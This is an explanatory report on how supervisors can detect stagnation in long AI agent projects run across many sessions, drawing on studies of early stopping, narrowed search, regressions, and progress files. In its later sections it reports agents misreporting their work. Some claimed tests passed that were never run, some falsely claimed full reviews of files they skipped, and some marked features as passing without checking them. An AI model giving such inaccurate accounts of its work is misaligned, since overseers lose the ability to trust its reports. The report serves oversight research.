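# Detecting stagnation in AI agent projects that span many sessions

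## What stagnation means when a project spans many sessions

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands, and edit code, and looks at the result before choosing its next action. Agents now take on projects that last for days or weeks, such as writing a compiler or searching for a mathematical proof. One conversation with a model usually can't hold that much work, so agents work in sessions, which are continuous stretches of work that each start with an empty or restored conversation. A project is all the sessions that work toward one goal on the same files or systems. It stagnates when the sessions continue but the product stops improving. A supervisor can easily miss this because each session may have done real work.

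### How a long project runs

Projects are split into sessions because of the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. According to Anthropic's guide to its coding tool Claude Code, the window holds the whole conversation, including every file the agent reads and every command output, and performance drops as the window fills. Windows have become large, and Anthropic's documentation lists one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for its model Claude Fable 5.2. But *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, points out that a system with a very long window can still start every session with no memory of earlier ones.

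What carries over from one session to the next depends on the harness, the software that starts sessions, gives the model tools and stores information between sessions. When a conversation grows too long, the harness can compact it by replacing the older part with a shorter summary, so that the same session can continue. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction* documents, this happens by default at 150,000 tokens. The model writes the summary, and everything before the summary drops out of the conversation. Alternatively, the harness can end the session and start a new one with an empty conversation and a handoff note from the previous session. An engineer at Anthropic found that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, began wrapping up too early as it neared what it took to be its limit. Starting fresh sessions fixed this, but compaction did not. The problem largely went away with the next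 model, and the engineer returned to one continuous session with compaction. The number of sessions in a project is therefore partly a design choice that changes as models change.

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes an agent that spent a few days writing a solver for the physics of the early universe. In a typical session, the agent reads a progress file that lists what is done, what fails and what comes next. It takes the next task, changes the code, and tests the output against an established program that solves the same equations. Then it saves the change to the project's version history and updates the progress file. Mishra-Sharma stresses that the file should include failed approaches, because later sessions will otherwise repeat them. Some harnesses formalize this routine. In one, described in notes on a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026),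 a first agent turns the request into a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passes its tests, and every later session begins by reading the progress file.

None of this requires a person to be present. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an endless loop that opened a new session in a fresh container whenever the last one finished. Early in 2026, sixteen agents working in parallel this way took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions to produce a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. Projects have since become much bigger. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, about 88 hours after the first agents started. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens,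 and staff passed useful intermediate results from one group of agents to another. That output would fill a million-token context window 130,000 times, so nobody supervises a project of this size by reading all of it.

Researchers often judge such a project from outside with hidden tests, which check the product but which the agent can neither see nor run. An agent that can see the tests may satisfy those tests and little else. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of agents that keep building on their own code, reports that one agent's web-page layout engine passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests included only 2 cases of that kind, while the hidden tests included 22. A drawback of hiding the tests is that the agent must decide for itself when the program is complete (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*).

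### What counts as stagnation, and what only looks like it

Stagnation means continued work on an unfinished project with no lasting gain toward its goal. The gain must last because a repair that the next session undoes doesn't help the project, and it must be toward the goal because sessions can also produce work that doesn't advance it. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, describe a deployed agent that ran for 61 cycles over six weeks. The agent judged its own work by criteria that rewarded new analysis, and it passed every cycle it evaluated while the real-world outcomes the project was meant to improve stagnated. Park and Choi offer this single anonymised deployment as motivation for their experiments rather than as proof, but it does show that stagnation happens outside a laboratory.

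The definition of stagnation sets no minimum duration. One flat session is no cause for concern, and the rules for declaring a plateau set how many are needed. A plateau is a period in which a progress measure stops rising, for any reason. Stagnation produces a plateau, but so do several harmless conditions, and a supervisor who confuses these with stagnation will intervene in the wrong way.

A project that looks stagnant may simply be finished. Agents often keep working after they have succeeded. To measure this, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step of an agent's run and later tested each distinct version. In their core settings, which cover two models and two sets of software faults, a median of 35–60% of the steps in a successful run came after the first correct fix. The agents spent most of those steps checking and looking around. *Done,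 But Still Working* (2026) reports a similar pattern: one model ran 18 more commands after its own test first passed. On a chart this looks the same as stagnation, but the right response is to stop the agent rather than help it. Stopping also protects the work a little, since in *Termination Lag* later edits permanently broke the fix in 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct one. All these runs were short, single-session repairs with a clear finish. Large projects seldom have one, so it will be harder to tell when they are finished.

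The agent may also be waiting. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Kiran Prakash, 2026) describes a stock-ordering agent that waits two days for a manager to approve a price and three weeks for the goods, with short bursts of activity in between. Nothing is wrong with that project, and a supervisor can usually confirm this by checking that some outside event is pending and when it is due. However, a slow job does not always justify the wait. Carlini found that an agent that couldn't tell how much time had passed would spend hours running tests instead of making progress, and gave it a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them.

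Counting the actions that move a task forward is not enough to identify stagnation either. In *Seeing Is Not Acting*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had four models manage simulated hospital cases, where some steps only become possible once others are done. Only 11.46% of actions advanced a case, but even an agent that completed a typical case would score just 30% if it used all 40 actions it was allowed, because such a case has only 12 advances.

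Exploration that has not yet produced gains is the hardest condition to tell from stagnation. *AutoRL* (2026) describes a system of agents that run and adjust the training of another model. Accuracy stayed at or below 29.74% for a long stretch, then reached 41.58% after the agents changed how strongly the training encouraged varied answers and added a penalty for circular answers. The agents in *Organon* (2026) rewrite their own search procedure as they work. In seven of the runs, the original procedure never improved on the starting program, and all the gains came after the first rewrite. On one programming-contest task, the best score was 3,669,081 before the first rewrite and 8,884,463 at the end.

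A supervisor with a strict rule about flat scores might have cancelled any of these runs before they improved. But runs that never leave their plateau are less appealing to publish, so these examples show that a flat stretch can end well but not how often it does. During a flat stretch, a supervisor can check whether the attempts differ from earlier ones, which is some evidence of exploration but doesn't guarantee a result.

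The last pattern that can be mistaken for project stagnation is a loop inside a single session, where the agent repeats an action and learns nothing from it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts a loop whenever an agent calls the same tool with exactly the same arguments three or more turns in a row. One model did so in 12.4% of samples and another in 28.9%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this kind of behavior stagnation, which it defines as a loop that runs without making progress toward the goal. Most of its detection methods look for near-identical actions or for scores that stop improving over a run of steps. These are sensible checks on a session, and the repetition checks require only one transcript (the record of a session's messages, tool calls and tool outputs). But a stagnating project may pass them all, because the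 agent can tackle a different fault in a different file each session without repeating a command.

### Seven productive sessions and one extra test

For example, an invented project has 200 hidden tests, 100 of which pass at the start. In each session the agent fixes some faults and, without noticing, breaks some things that were working. For simplicity, each fault corresponds to one test.

| Session | Tests fixed | Tests broken | Net change | Tests passing afterwards |
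|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | +18 | 118 |
| 2 | 15 | 3 | +12 | 130 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | +6 | 136 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | +1 | 137 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | −1 | 136 |
| 6 | 11 | 10 | +1 | 137 |
| 7 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 137 |
| 8 | 10 | 11 | −1 | 136 |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | +1 | 137 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 137 |

The first three sessions add 36 passing tests. In sessions 4 to 10, the agent can truthfully report 68 fixes, but it also breaks 67 tests, so the number of passing tests rises by only one. The project is not finished, since 63 tests still fail. It is not waiting for anything, and there may be no loop within any session.

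The agent also doesn't slow down much, fixing 10 tests in session 4 and 9 in session 10. But the number of tests it breaks per session rises from 2 in the first session to about 10. Only 64 tests were failing when session 4 began, so at least four of the 68 fixes repaired something that session 4 or a later session had broken.

The numbers are made up, but Carlini saw the same mechanism near the end of his compiler project, when new features frequently broke existing functions. He built an automatic check to stop changes that did this. The project had stalled in a different way earlier, when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Any of them could have correctly reported that it had fixed a bug. Progress resumed once Carlini used an existing compiler for most of the kernel's files, which gave each agent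 different bugs to find.

### What a supervisor needs

The sections below assess six sources of information about a project: the agents' own reports, persistent logs, memory summaries, progress metrics, the history of the code, and monitors outside the agent. The invented project shows roughly what information these sources need to provide.

The trouble is visible in the table only because the same 200 tests run after each session, so the last column means the same thing in every row. Real projects rarely have such a consistent measure. For a while, Mishra-Sharma's agent tested its solver at a single setting of the physical parameters, so a clean result in that period meant less than a clean result later. A measure can also miss progress. When Carlini's compiler reached a 99% pass rate on its test suite, the agents moved on to compiling real programs such as SQLite and Redis. The pass rate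 had almost no room left to rise, so anyone watching it alone could have mistaken the move to harder work for a stall.

Test results also have to be kept from one session to the next. An agent that starts session 8 with an empty conversation knows about session 5 only what the harness has kept. If the handoff notes list only repairs, then by the end of session 10 they accurately list 115 repairs but don't show that the project has gained only 37 passing tests. A useful record therefore includes results as well as work done, preferably with the names of the passing tests, because the total stays at 137 whether the agent did nothing all session or fixed nine tests and broke nine others.

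Finally, a person, another model or a short script has to read the rows together. Session 7 alone, with nine fixed, nine broken and no net change, could be an off day. Even a complete and honest transcript of it would not show that the score was 137 three sessions earlier, and this limit matters a good deal for outside monitors. Comparing ten sessions takes a minute, but comparing thousands has to rely on a few figures from each, so choosing those figures is most of the job.

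## How agents keep working after progress stops

An agent in a loop always finds something to do, so it can stay busy long after the project has stopped improving. Four causes recur in studies of long coding runs: the agent's own checks stop finding faults, it picks remaining tasks that matter little, a long conversation narrows what it tries, or its changes break parts that already worked. These causes overlap but need different remedies.

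The most detailed evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, who were testing whether an agent writes a better program when it can hand parts of the job to subagents, which are helper agents with their own conversations. Most of their tasks come from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which the agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. The agent gets the documentation, some example inputs and a working copy of the original, called the reference program, which it may run but not take apart. It can therefore feed any input to both programs and compare the results. The score comes from hidden tests, whose results the agent doesn't see. The researchers saved the code every five minutes in ordinary runs and every ten in the longest ones, then ran the hidden tests on every saved version to see when progress stopped.

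An ordinary run ends when the agent declares the task complete. On 30 randomly drawn ProgramBench tasks, using subagents raised the average final score by 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on the model, and roughly tripled the cost. Two identical runs on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so small differences in this study are weak evidence. The gain was larger on hard tasks, and most of what follows came from trying to explain this.

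### When the agent's own checks stop finding faults

An agent that can't see the tests has to find its own mistakes, and once its checks pass, it knows of nothing left to fix. Lyu and colleagues read 17 runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone on seven hard tasks. In every run, the agent stopped right after a check passed, though many hidden tests still failed. The checks were narrow. Its tests for a database tool, for example, never connected to a database. For a typing-practice program, it merged normal output and error messages into one stream before checking them, so it couldn't notice that the program sent error messages to the wrong place. That mistake caused between 56 and 75 hidden tests to fail in each run.

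These agents stopped too early, which is not yet stagnation. But many harnesses start another session whenever the agent stops, and then the same blind spot can stall a project indefinitely. The researchers saw something similar in two runs with another model, MiniMax-M3. They told it to continue each time it stopped, and it declared itself done ten times in a row. Its scores ended at 22.2% and 25.5%, about the same as when it wasn't told to continue. They concluded that this model had no room left to improve, so better checks might not have helped it either.

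Better checks did help GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers added one sentence to the task, telling the agent to run the reference program across all its commands, options and input formats and record the results before writing any code, then check each one before finishing. They tried this on 16 hard tasks and repeated the test with two later models.

| Model | Average score alone | Gain from subagents | Gain from the probing sentence | Average minutes before a lone agent stopped |
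|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 points | +6.7 points | 32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 points | +0.8 points | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 points | −1.5 points | 67 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence recovered about three quarters of the gain from subagents. It raised the cost by 50%, while subagents nearly quadrupled it. But the median gain was only 1.3 points, because a handful of tasks account for most of the average improvement. The score rose from 47% to 75% on one of them, a database schema tool called atlas, and fell by 17 points on another task.

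The sentence made almost no difference with the two later models. GPT-6.1 Sol may check enough without it, since it works twice as long before stopping. The sentence also requires a reference program, which most real projects lack. On four tasks with only a written specification, the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to check every example in the specification instead, and its score dropped on all four. The sentence is easy to try, but there is no reason to expect it to work everywhere.

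Giving an agent real feedback may be more reliable than instructing it to look for feedback. On one task without a reference program, the researchers let the agent run 93 of the 461 hidden tests. A lone agent then scored 86.7% on the other 368, compared with 71.5% in runs without visible tests, and subagents no longer gave any advantage. The size of the effect is uncertain because this was one task with a single run of the lone agent.

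### The wrong remaining work

Lyu and colleagues studied what happens when an agent isn't allowed to stop by giving it up to 20 hours to work. Whenever it stopped, it received a message with the time remaining and a request to keep comparing the two programs on new inputs. One of the tasks was delta, a program that displays the differences between versions of a file. A lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent's program passed 706 of the 949 hidden tests after 10.5 hours and 714 after 20 hours.

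The agent was busy the whole time. By hour 6, its output matched the reference program's byte for byte on all 34 examples supplied with the task. After that, no outside evidence pointed to a fault. The reference program could still expose mistakes, but only on inputs the agent came up with itself. Between hours 12 and 13, the agent wrote a generator that produced 500 random test cases in eight mock programming languages, which would satisfy an instruction to try new inputs. It then began fixing the mismatches.

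In the last six hours, the agent spent 79% of its rounds of editing and testing on fixing generated cases, compared with 0.3% in the first six. Early in the run, each round added an average of 0.69 passing hidden tests. By the end, the average was 0.006, or about one test every 170 rounds. The agent was fixing real differences between the two programs, but the hidden tests covered almost none of them.

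The remaining failures clustered in features that the agent had stopped working on. Many concerned submodules (projects nested inside other projects), navigation, and blame (a display of who last changed each line). Among the last 590 rounds, the researchers could identify only five that tried blame and none that tried submodules or navigation. Of the 235 tests still failing at the end, 218 had produced the same output for the last nine and a half hours.

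Lack of ability does not explain many of the missing features, because a separate 4.3-hour run with subagents passed 143 of those 235 tests. In that run, the main agent assigned 36 new tasks sorted by feature, which kept the subagents working across unfinished areas.

The agent kept track of its work. The harness compacted the conversation 15 times, and each summary identified the exact generated case the agent was repairing. Repeated summaries lose information in other projects, but here they accurately preserved a poor target, which may have helped keep the agent working on it.

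Only 12 hidden tests changed between passing and failing in those nine and a half hours, so the agent also wasn't breaking things as fast as it fixed them, as the agent in the invented project was.

The agent neglected some features completely, but more often it looked at a feature late or with too few inputs. An 8.5-hour run that used subagents scored much higher and passed 165 tests that the lone agent failed. For 144 of those tests, the lone agent had compared the feature with the reference program at some point.

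Merge conflicts, which occur when two people change the same lines of a file, show how little such a comparison can mean. The agent first tried them after about an hour and a half, and most of its later checks reused the supplied example files, which contain one ordinary conflict. It could truthfully have told a supervisor that it had tested merge conflicts, but at the end it passed 5 of the 20 hidden tests on them, while the run with subagents passed 18.

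Another model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, also stalled on delta. Working alone for eight hours, it stayed at 74.8% for almost five hours while it wrote about 2,800 more lines of code. After the harness told it to continue, it gained 3.6 points from a three-line fix to a label. No one could have told from the amount of work during those five hours that such a small change was missing.

The GPT-5.6 Sol case is one resumed session on one task, delta. The researchers chose delta because a lone agent had scored lowest there and subagents had gained most, so they expect its effects to be larger than usual. They don't use the case to estimate how often agents get stuck this way. The session also took place within a single conversation. In a project of many sessions, a handoff note could pass on the same narrow target, but this run didn't test that.

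### How a long conversation narrows the search

A long conversation can contribute to stagnation because it fills with the agent's recent attempts, and the next attempt tends to resemble them. Lyu and colleagues tested this by taking the code that a lone agent had written after 8 to 12 hours, when its score was rising only slowly, and continuing from it in two ways. In one, the agent resumed its old conversation and relied on automatic compaction. In the other, an agent started with an empty conversation, which the researchers cleared every three hours.

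The experiment used two models on three tasks: delta; lightningcss, a program that shrinks web style sheets; and solar, a compiler for the Solidity programming language. After the first hour, the chain of fresh sessions was ahead in all six comparisons. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the lead was only 0.3 to 0.7 points, far less than the usual difference between runs with the same setup. Still, if each comparison were a coin toss, a side named in advance would win all six only once in 64 times.

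The early lead usually faded, and the final scores were close in five of the six comparisons. The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol on delta. After each run had cost $153 in total, the two chains of fresh sessions had reached 91.7% and 89.3%, while the agent that kept its conversation had reached 82.5%.

The transcripts show that the fresh sessions covered more features than the resumed agent. In the hour after the split, the resumed agent made 55 comparisons with the reference program, and 52 of them concerned syntax highlighting for many programming languages, the only open item listed in the old conversation. Only one of the 173 failing tests involved highlighting, and the agent ended the hour passing the same 776 tests as before. Two fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, wrote new comparison scripts, and covered 37 and 22 features, compared with 6 for the resumed agent. They gained 19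 and 48 tests. The resumed conversation was compacted shortly after the split, but compaction did not start the narrowing, because the agent had already begun to narrow its work in the three hours before.

A fresh start closed only part of the gap between the lone agent and a run with subagents. With GPT-5.6 Sol on delta, the two chains gained 25 and 43 tests over 12 hours but remained well below a run with subagents at equal cost. The researchers link the remaining gap to code structure, since the lone agent had written the whole program in one file.

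In 4 of the 11 handovers in their experiment, the new session's first build overwrote its only copy of the reference program. The first agent had stored a spare copy outside the project folder, but the handover did not include it. The researchers repeated these four handovers with the copy restored. In an unattended project, a new session could lose its best source of feedback in the same way, and nobody would be there to repeat the run.

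Agents narrow their search even when they see a score after every attempt, so too little feedback can't be the whole explanation. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents four optimization tasks, such as solving a programming-contest puzzle or making a short routine finish in fewer processor cycles. All the agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and each run had a budget of $20 or $40. On the contest puzzle, a lone agent began by changing around 100 lines at a time and ended up changing only a few. By the end, it also wrote much less reasoning per attempt.

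On the processor task, lone agents produced nothing new in 532 of 763 turns, and these turns used 66% of the money. In all but one of those turns, the agent read at most one file, changed nothing and said that it had reached a plateau. One agent had cut its routine to 1,710 cycles when it wrote, "I've reached the practical limit of this machine configuration". It later reached 1,644 cycles, and a team of agents with the same budget reached 1,077.

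Another agent spent eleven turns in a row working out a promising design without trying it. It first rejected the design because of a mistaken estimate, then corrected the estimate but rejected the design again because the change looked too complex and risky. A supervisor who read only its reasoning would have seen new ideas throughout.

As a remedy for stalling, Tan and colleagues propose that the harness discard the conversation and every record of earlier attempts, keep the best program so far with its score, and start again. They tested this on runs of the contest puzzle that had already stalled, giving each agent 30 more attempts, either continuing as before or restarting this way.

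| Setup | Gain if it continued | Gain after forgetting | Cost of continuing | Cost after forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Four agents that see one another's programs | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Each gain is an average of only three runs, which varied a lot. The 9.2% gain, for example, had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points. But forgetting did better than continuing in all three setups, and it cost less because short conversations are cheaper to process. It also led agents to make larger changes, with a median of 40 lines in the first ten attempts afterward, compared with 6 for agents that continued. This effect faded as the new conversations grew. Later resets also produced smaller gains than the first, at least partly because the programs were approaching the best possible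 score.

Resetting an agent may not bring an immediate gain. In one team on the processor task, progress had slowed at 1,201 cycles. After the reset, one agent tried a very different method. Its first version was worse, at 1,409 cycles, and its second only matched the starting point. The agent then borrowed a trick from another team member and reached 1,136. A rule that rejected any approach after two failures would have ended this one just before it worked.

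It is less clear what a reset should discard. Fresh sessions in the delta experiment kept the project's files, including the notes, while resets in the optimization experiments kept only the best program. Neither team tried the other's kind of reset, so their results don't show whether the old conversation or the old records caused the harm.

Mishra-Sharma advises recording failed approaches, which is a reason to keep the notes. Whether to keep them probably depends on the project. When one score measures everything, the best program contains most of what the earlier attempts achieved. In a program with hundreds of features, a list of what nobody has checked yet is worth keeping because the code can't replace it.

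In principle, the agent could notice the stall itself and report it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ability. At each step of a task, an agent had to estimate the minimum and maximum it would still need to spend, and warn if it was unlikely to finish. Across four environments, five leading models were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to complete. More capable agents were not reliably better at this (the correlation was about 0.35), though Lin and colleagues found that training can improve it.

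These estimates concern the resources needed to finish a task, not progress across many sessions. But they show that agents can be too optimistic or too pessimistic about their position. Agents in *BAGEN* kept working when they should have warned someone, while those on the processor task reported a limit that did not exist. Whether a project continues should therefore not depend only on the agent's own assessment.

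### Changes that break finished parts

The stalled agents described so far mostly kept their gains, but others lose theirs, sometimes without noticing. In one run on the Solidity compiler, a main agent working with subagents added two checks to code that every input passes through. One check rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern that occurs in every import line. Within half an hour, 160 hidden tests went from passing to failing, and 157 of them were still failing at the end of the run.

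The agent had tested both changes, but with stored one-line programs that had empty function bodies and never reached the faulty code. In 14 of 15 similar breaks in runs with subagents, Lyu and colleagues also found that the agent ran tests after the harmful change, but none used an input that the change now rejected.

Four new sessions, two with subagents and two without, then received the damaged compiler. All four wrote their own multi-line inputs, found the line-break fault within 4 to 38 minutes and fixed it. Between 58% and 77% of the tests they newly passed were ones the two checks had broken. A new session can therefore get a score rising again without any new idea, just by testing the program differently. A supervisor who compares the score only with its value at the start of that session would count the repair as new progress.

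Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopsBench*, looked for this kind of damage under several methods of keeping an agent working. Their 112 tasks come from university courses, open-source projects and published research code. Each task consists of units with their own tests, and later units build on earlier ones. Once a test has passed, the benchmark keeps running it and records a regression if it later fails. The agent can run the tests itself, but it doesn't see the benchmark's results.

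Continuing after the first stop helped. The strongest combination, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, completed 25% of the tasks when an outer loop restarted it on the remaining work, and 17% without the loop. But all four methods compared for keeping an agent going caused regressions, at 0.13 to 0.36 per run. One of them, the Ralph loop, starts a fresh session for the remaining work, so clearing the conversation does not by itself protect finished work. Its rate was fairly low, at 0.17, but it also completed only 8% of the tasks, so there was less finished work to break.

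How common the damage is remains uncertain. In a separate measurement, Li and colleagues report that previously passing tests failed in 4.83% of checks with Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) and 7.11% with Claude Code. Those rates seem to imply far more breakage than one regression in every three runs. *LoopsBench* is therefore better evidence that regressions persist under different loops than of how often they occur, and its models date from the first months of 2026 or earlier. It also records agents choosing the wrong work in a familiar way, leaving demanding units unwritten and moving on to easier ones.

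The C compiler project, described in an account dated February 5, 2026 (Willison, 2026), is the longest of these cases. Both new features and bug fixes broke working functions. Carlini tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining weaknesses but did not fully succeed. To start on common PC processors, Linux needs 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The compiler's output for this step never got below 60 kilobytes, so the agents gave up and called an existing compiler instead.

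Every session in that project began with an empty conversation, so an overgrown conversation can't explain why it stalled. Carlini thought the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. His results with earlier models on the same project give this some support. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Each model got further before stalling, which would be surprising if the harness alone had been limiting progress.

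Carlini's account ends with Opus 4.6, but the Solidity task, which also involves a compiler, gives some idea of what later models can do. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 66.4% of the hidden tests after about eight hours, and Opus 5.5 passed 81.3% in the same time. GPT-6.1 Sol reached about 92%, though it took 20 hours.

Newer models can also break finished work less often. Lyu and colleagues counted periods in which at least five working tests failed and most of them later recovered. For a lone agent, these fell from 0.27 per hour with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.05 with GPT-6.1 Sol. With subagents, the rate hardly changed, from 0.32 to 0.33, so a better model may not help when many agents work on a project at once. Progress can also still slow near the end of a run. Working alone on the Solidity compiler, Opus 5.5 gained less than one point in its last two hours, with almost a fifth of the hidden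 tests still failing.

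## Agents' reports and the project's persistent logs

When a session ends, the agent usually writes a short message about what it did. The harness separately records the commands the agent ran, the files it changed and the output it got back. The agent can leave things out of its message or get them wrong, but supervisors often read the message as if it were a summary of the harness's record. These mistakes matter more in a project of many sessions, because the agent in a later session may rely on an earlier message without checking the record.

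### How much of the work a report mentions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' final reports with the recorded actions in 5,115 coding sessions. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers recorded while working on their own projects. The researchers split each report into claims and matched each claim to at most one action, such as reading a file or running a command. On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions.

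Much of this omission is unavoidable. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made only four claims. Even if each claim matched a different action, four claims would cover about 7% of such a session. A report that listed every action would be as long as the record, and a reader has little need to know about every file the agent opened.

The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct which types of action the session contained. It scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Length explains much of this result too, since a list of four correct actions would score only 0.13 against a record of 59. For supervisors, a short report is a weak sign of a bad session, because when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the report had left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the work than in other sessions.

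Reports can also resemble the agent's original plan more than the work it did. In 2,327 sessions, the agent had stated a plan that the researchers could compare with both the record and the report. When the agent did what it had planned, its report tended to follow the sequence of work. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead (correlation 0.55). The measure is coarse because reports contain so few claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't suggest that agents do this on purpose. But if several sessions start from the same plan, their reports could describe steady progress through it even when the agents did something else.

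### When the report is wrong

Some reports contain claims that the record doesn't support. In one SWE-chat session, the agent wrote that all tests passed, but it had never run a test. The only commands in the record were text searches of the test files. Another agent said that it had pushed its changes to the server, though it had only checked their status.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common such claims are. They asked a small language model to judge whether the record supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model marked 67% of these claims as supported, and the human reader marked 36%. The two agreed only slightly more often than chance, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

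Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided part of this problem by choosing a claim that a script can check. They tested twelve models as agents on five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set fit into every model's context window, so no agent lacked room to read it all. The script counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file had reached the agent.

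Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The task asked them to explain how they scoped their review, so they had an obvious chance to mention the gap. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs they falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% they didn't disclose that anything was missing. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. Claude Opus 5 gave misleading reports in 59% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, and GPT-5.6-luna gave them in 96%, the highest.

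The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each set of files, which allowed them to see what the unread files cost.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

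Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. Agents that made a false claim missed more than half of the defects, and their readers had no warning of this.

Neither more help nor more capable models solved the problem. In a separate experiment with six models, agents required to use subagents covered more files, but when a review was still incomplete, 83–100% of reports were misleading, depending on the model. OpenAI has tried to correct similar behavior by rewarding models in training for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

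These rates apply to demanding reviews rather than to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large, interconnected sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-chat to study reports from ordinary development work. The researchers collected cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent then admitted a mistake, and they classified 339 of the disputed claims. The agent had overstated its success in 69.3% of them. Smaller groups of claims misdescribed what the agent had observed or done (13.3%), gave an unproven or incorrect technical explanation (12.4%), or credited real work to the wrong file or version (8.3%).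 These figures cover only mistakes that a user noticed, and a failed repair may be easier to notice than a faulty explanation.

In a separate random sample of 435 reports, Yang and colleagues also found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Many of these claims came from agents that had done real work. One agent merged code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported that it was done. But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the version the user wanted to update had not changed. Another agent reported that a new release was running normally, but the health check it relied on had tested the previous release.

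Errors can also enter the project's permanent files. One agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. The project's status file also contained the wrong number, and the agent corrected it only after the user asked how the total had jumped, which nobody would have done in an unattended project.

Software can catch many of these claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and check each one against the session's record. They tested it on 2,356 claims from the random sample. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

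The detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the simple question, and 91% of its alarms were correct, compared with 79%. Its macro-F1, which averages its scores on faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.1%, compared with 80.4%. The detector did far better than the judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had to abandon, but the two studies used different models and standards. Yang and colleagues accepted the normal effects of a successful command as evidence, while Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for an action in the record that supported the claim.

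Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss a stagnating project. In the invented project, the reported fixes were all real, so each would pass a check against its own session. The studies examined reports one at a time, so they don't show how often a false claim misleads the next session. This could easily happen, since an agent that reads "all files reviewed" has little reason to open the files that an earlier session skipped.

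### Progress files

The simplest record that outlasts a session is the progress file. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes such a file as a response to two problems. Agents tried to build too much at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that earlier sessions had built a lot and declare the job finished.

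Anthropic's remedy was a list of features that the first session wrote and later sessions worked through. For a copy of Anthropic's chat website, the list had more than 200 entries, each with steps for checking the feature and a field called "passes" that started as false. A later session could judge how much work remained by counting the entries still marked false, rather than by looking at how much code existed. A separate text file recorded what each session had done.

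Agents can edit the project's feature list, so its format matters. According to AI Engineer, Anthropic's team chose JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it. JR Academy, a coding school, recommends making the list immutable so that an agent can't finish the project by deleting the hard features.

If the agent changes "passes" to true, though, the entry is just another of its claims. ericfode writes in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's post, that agents often marked features complete without checking that they worked end to end. An entry can also go out of date when a later change breaks the feature. In the invented project, a list that nobody rechecked could have kept growing while the real number of passing tests stayed around 137. The harness can prevent both problems by running the checks after every session and setting the values itself.

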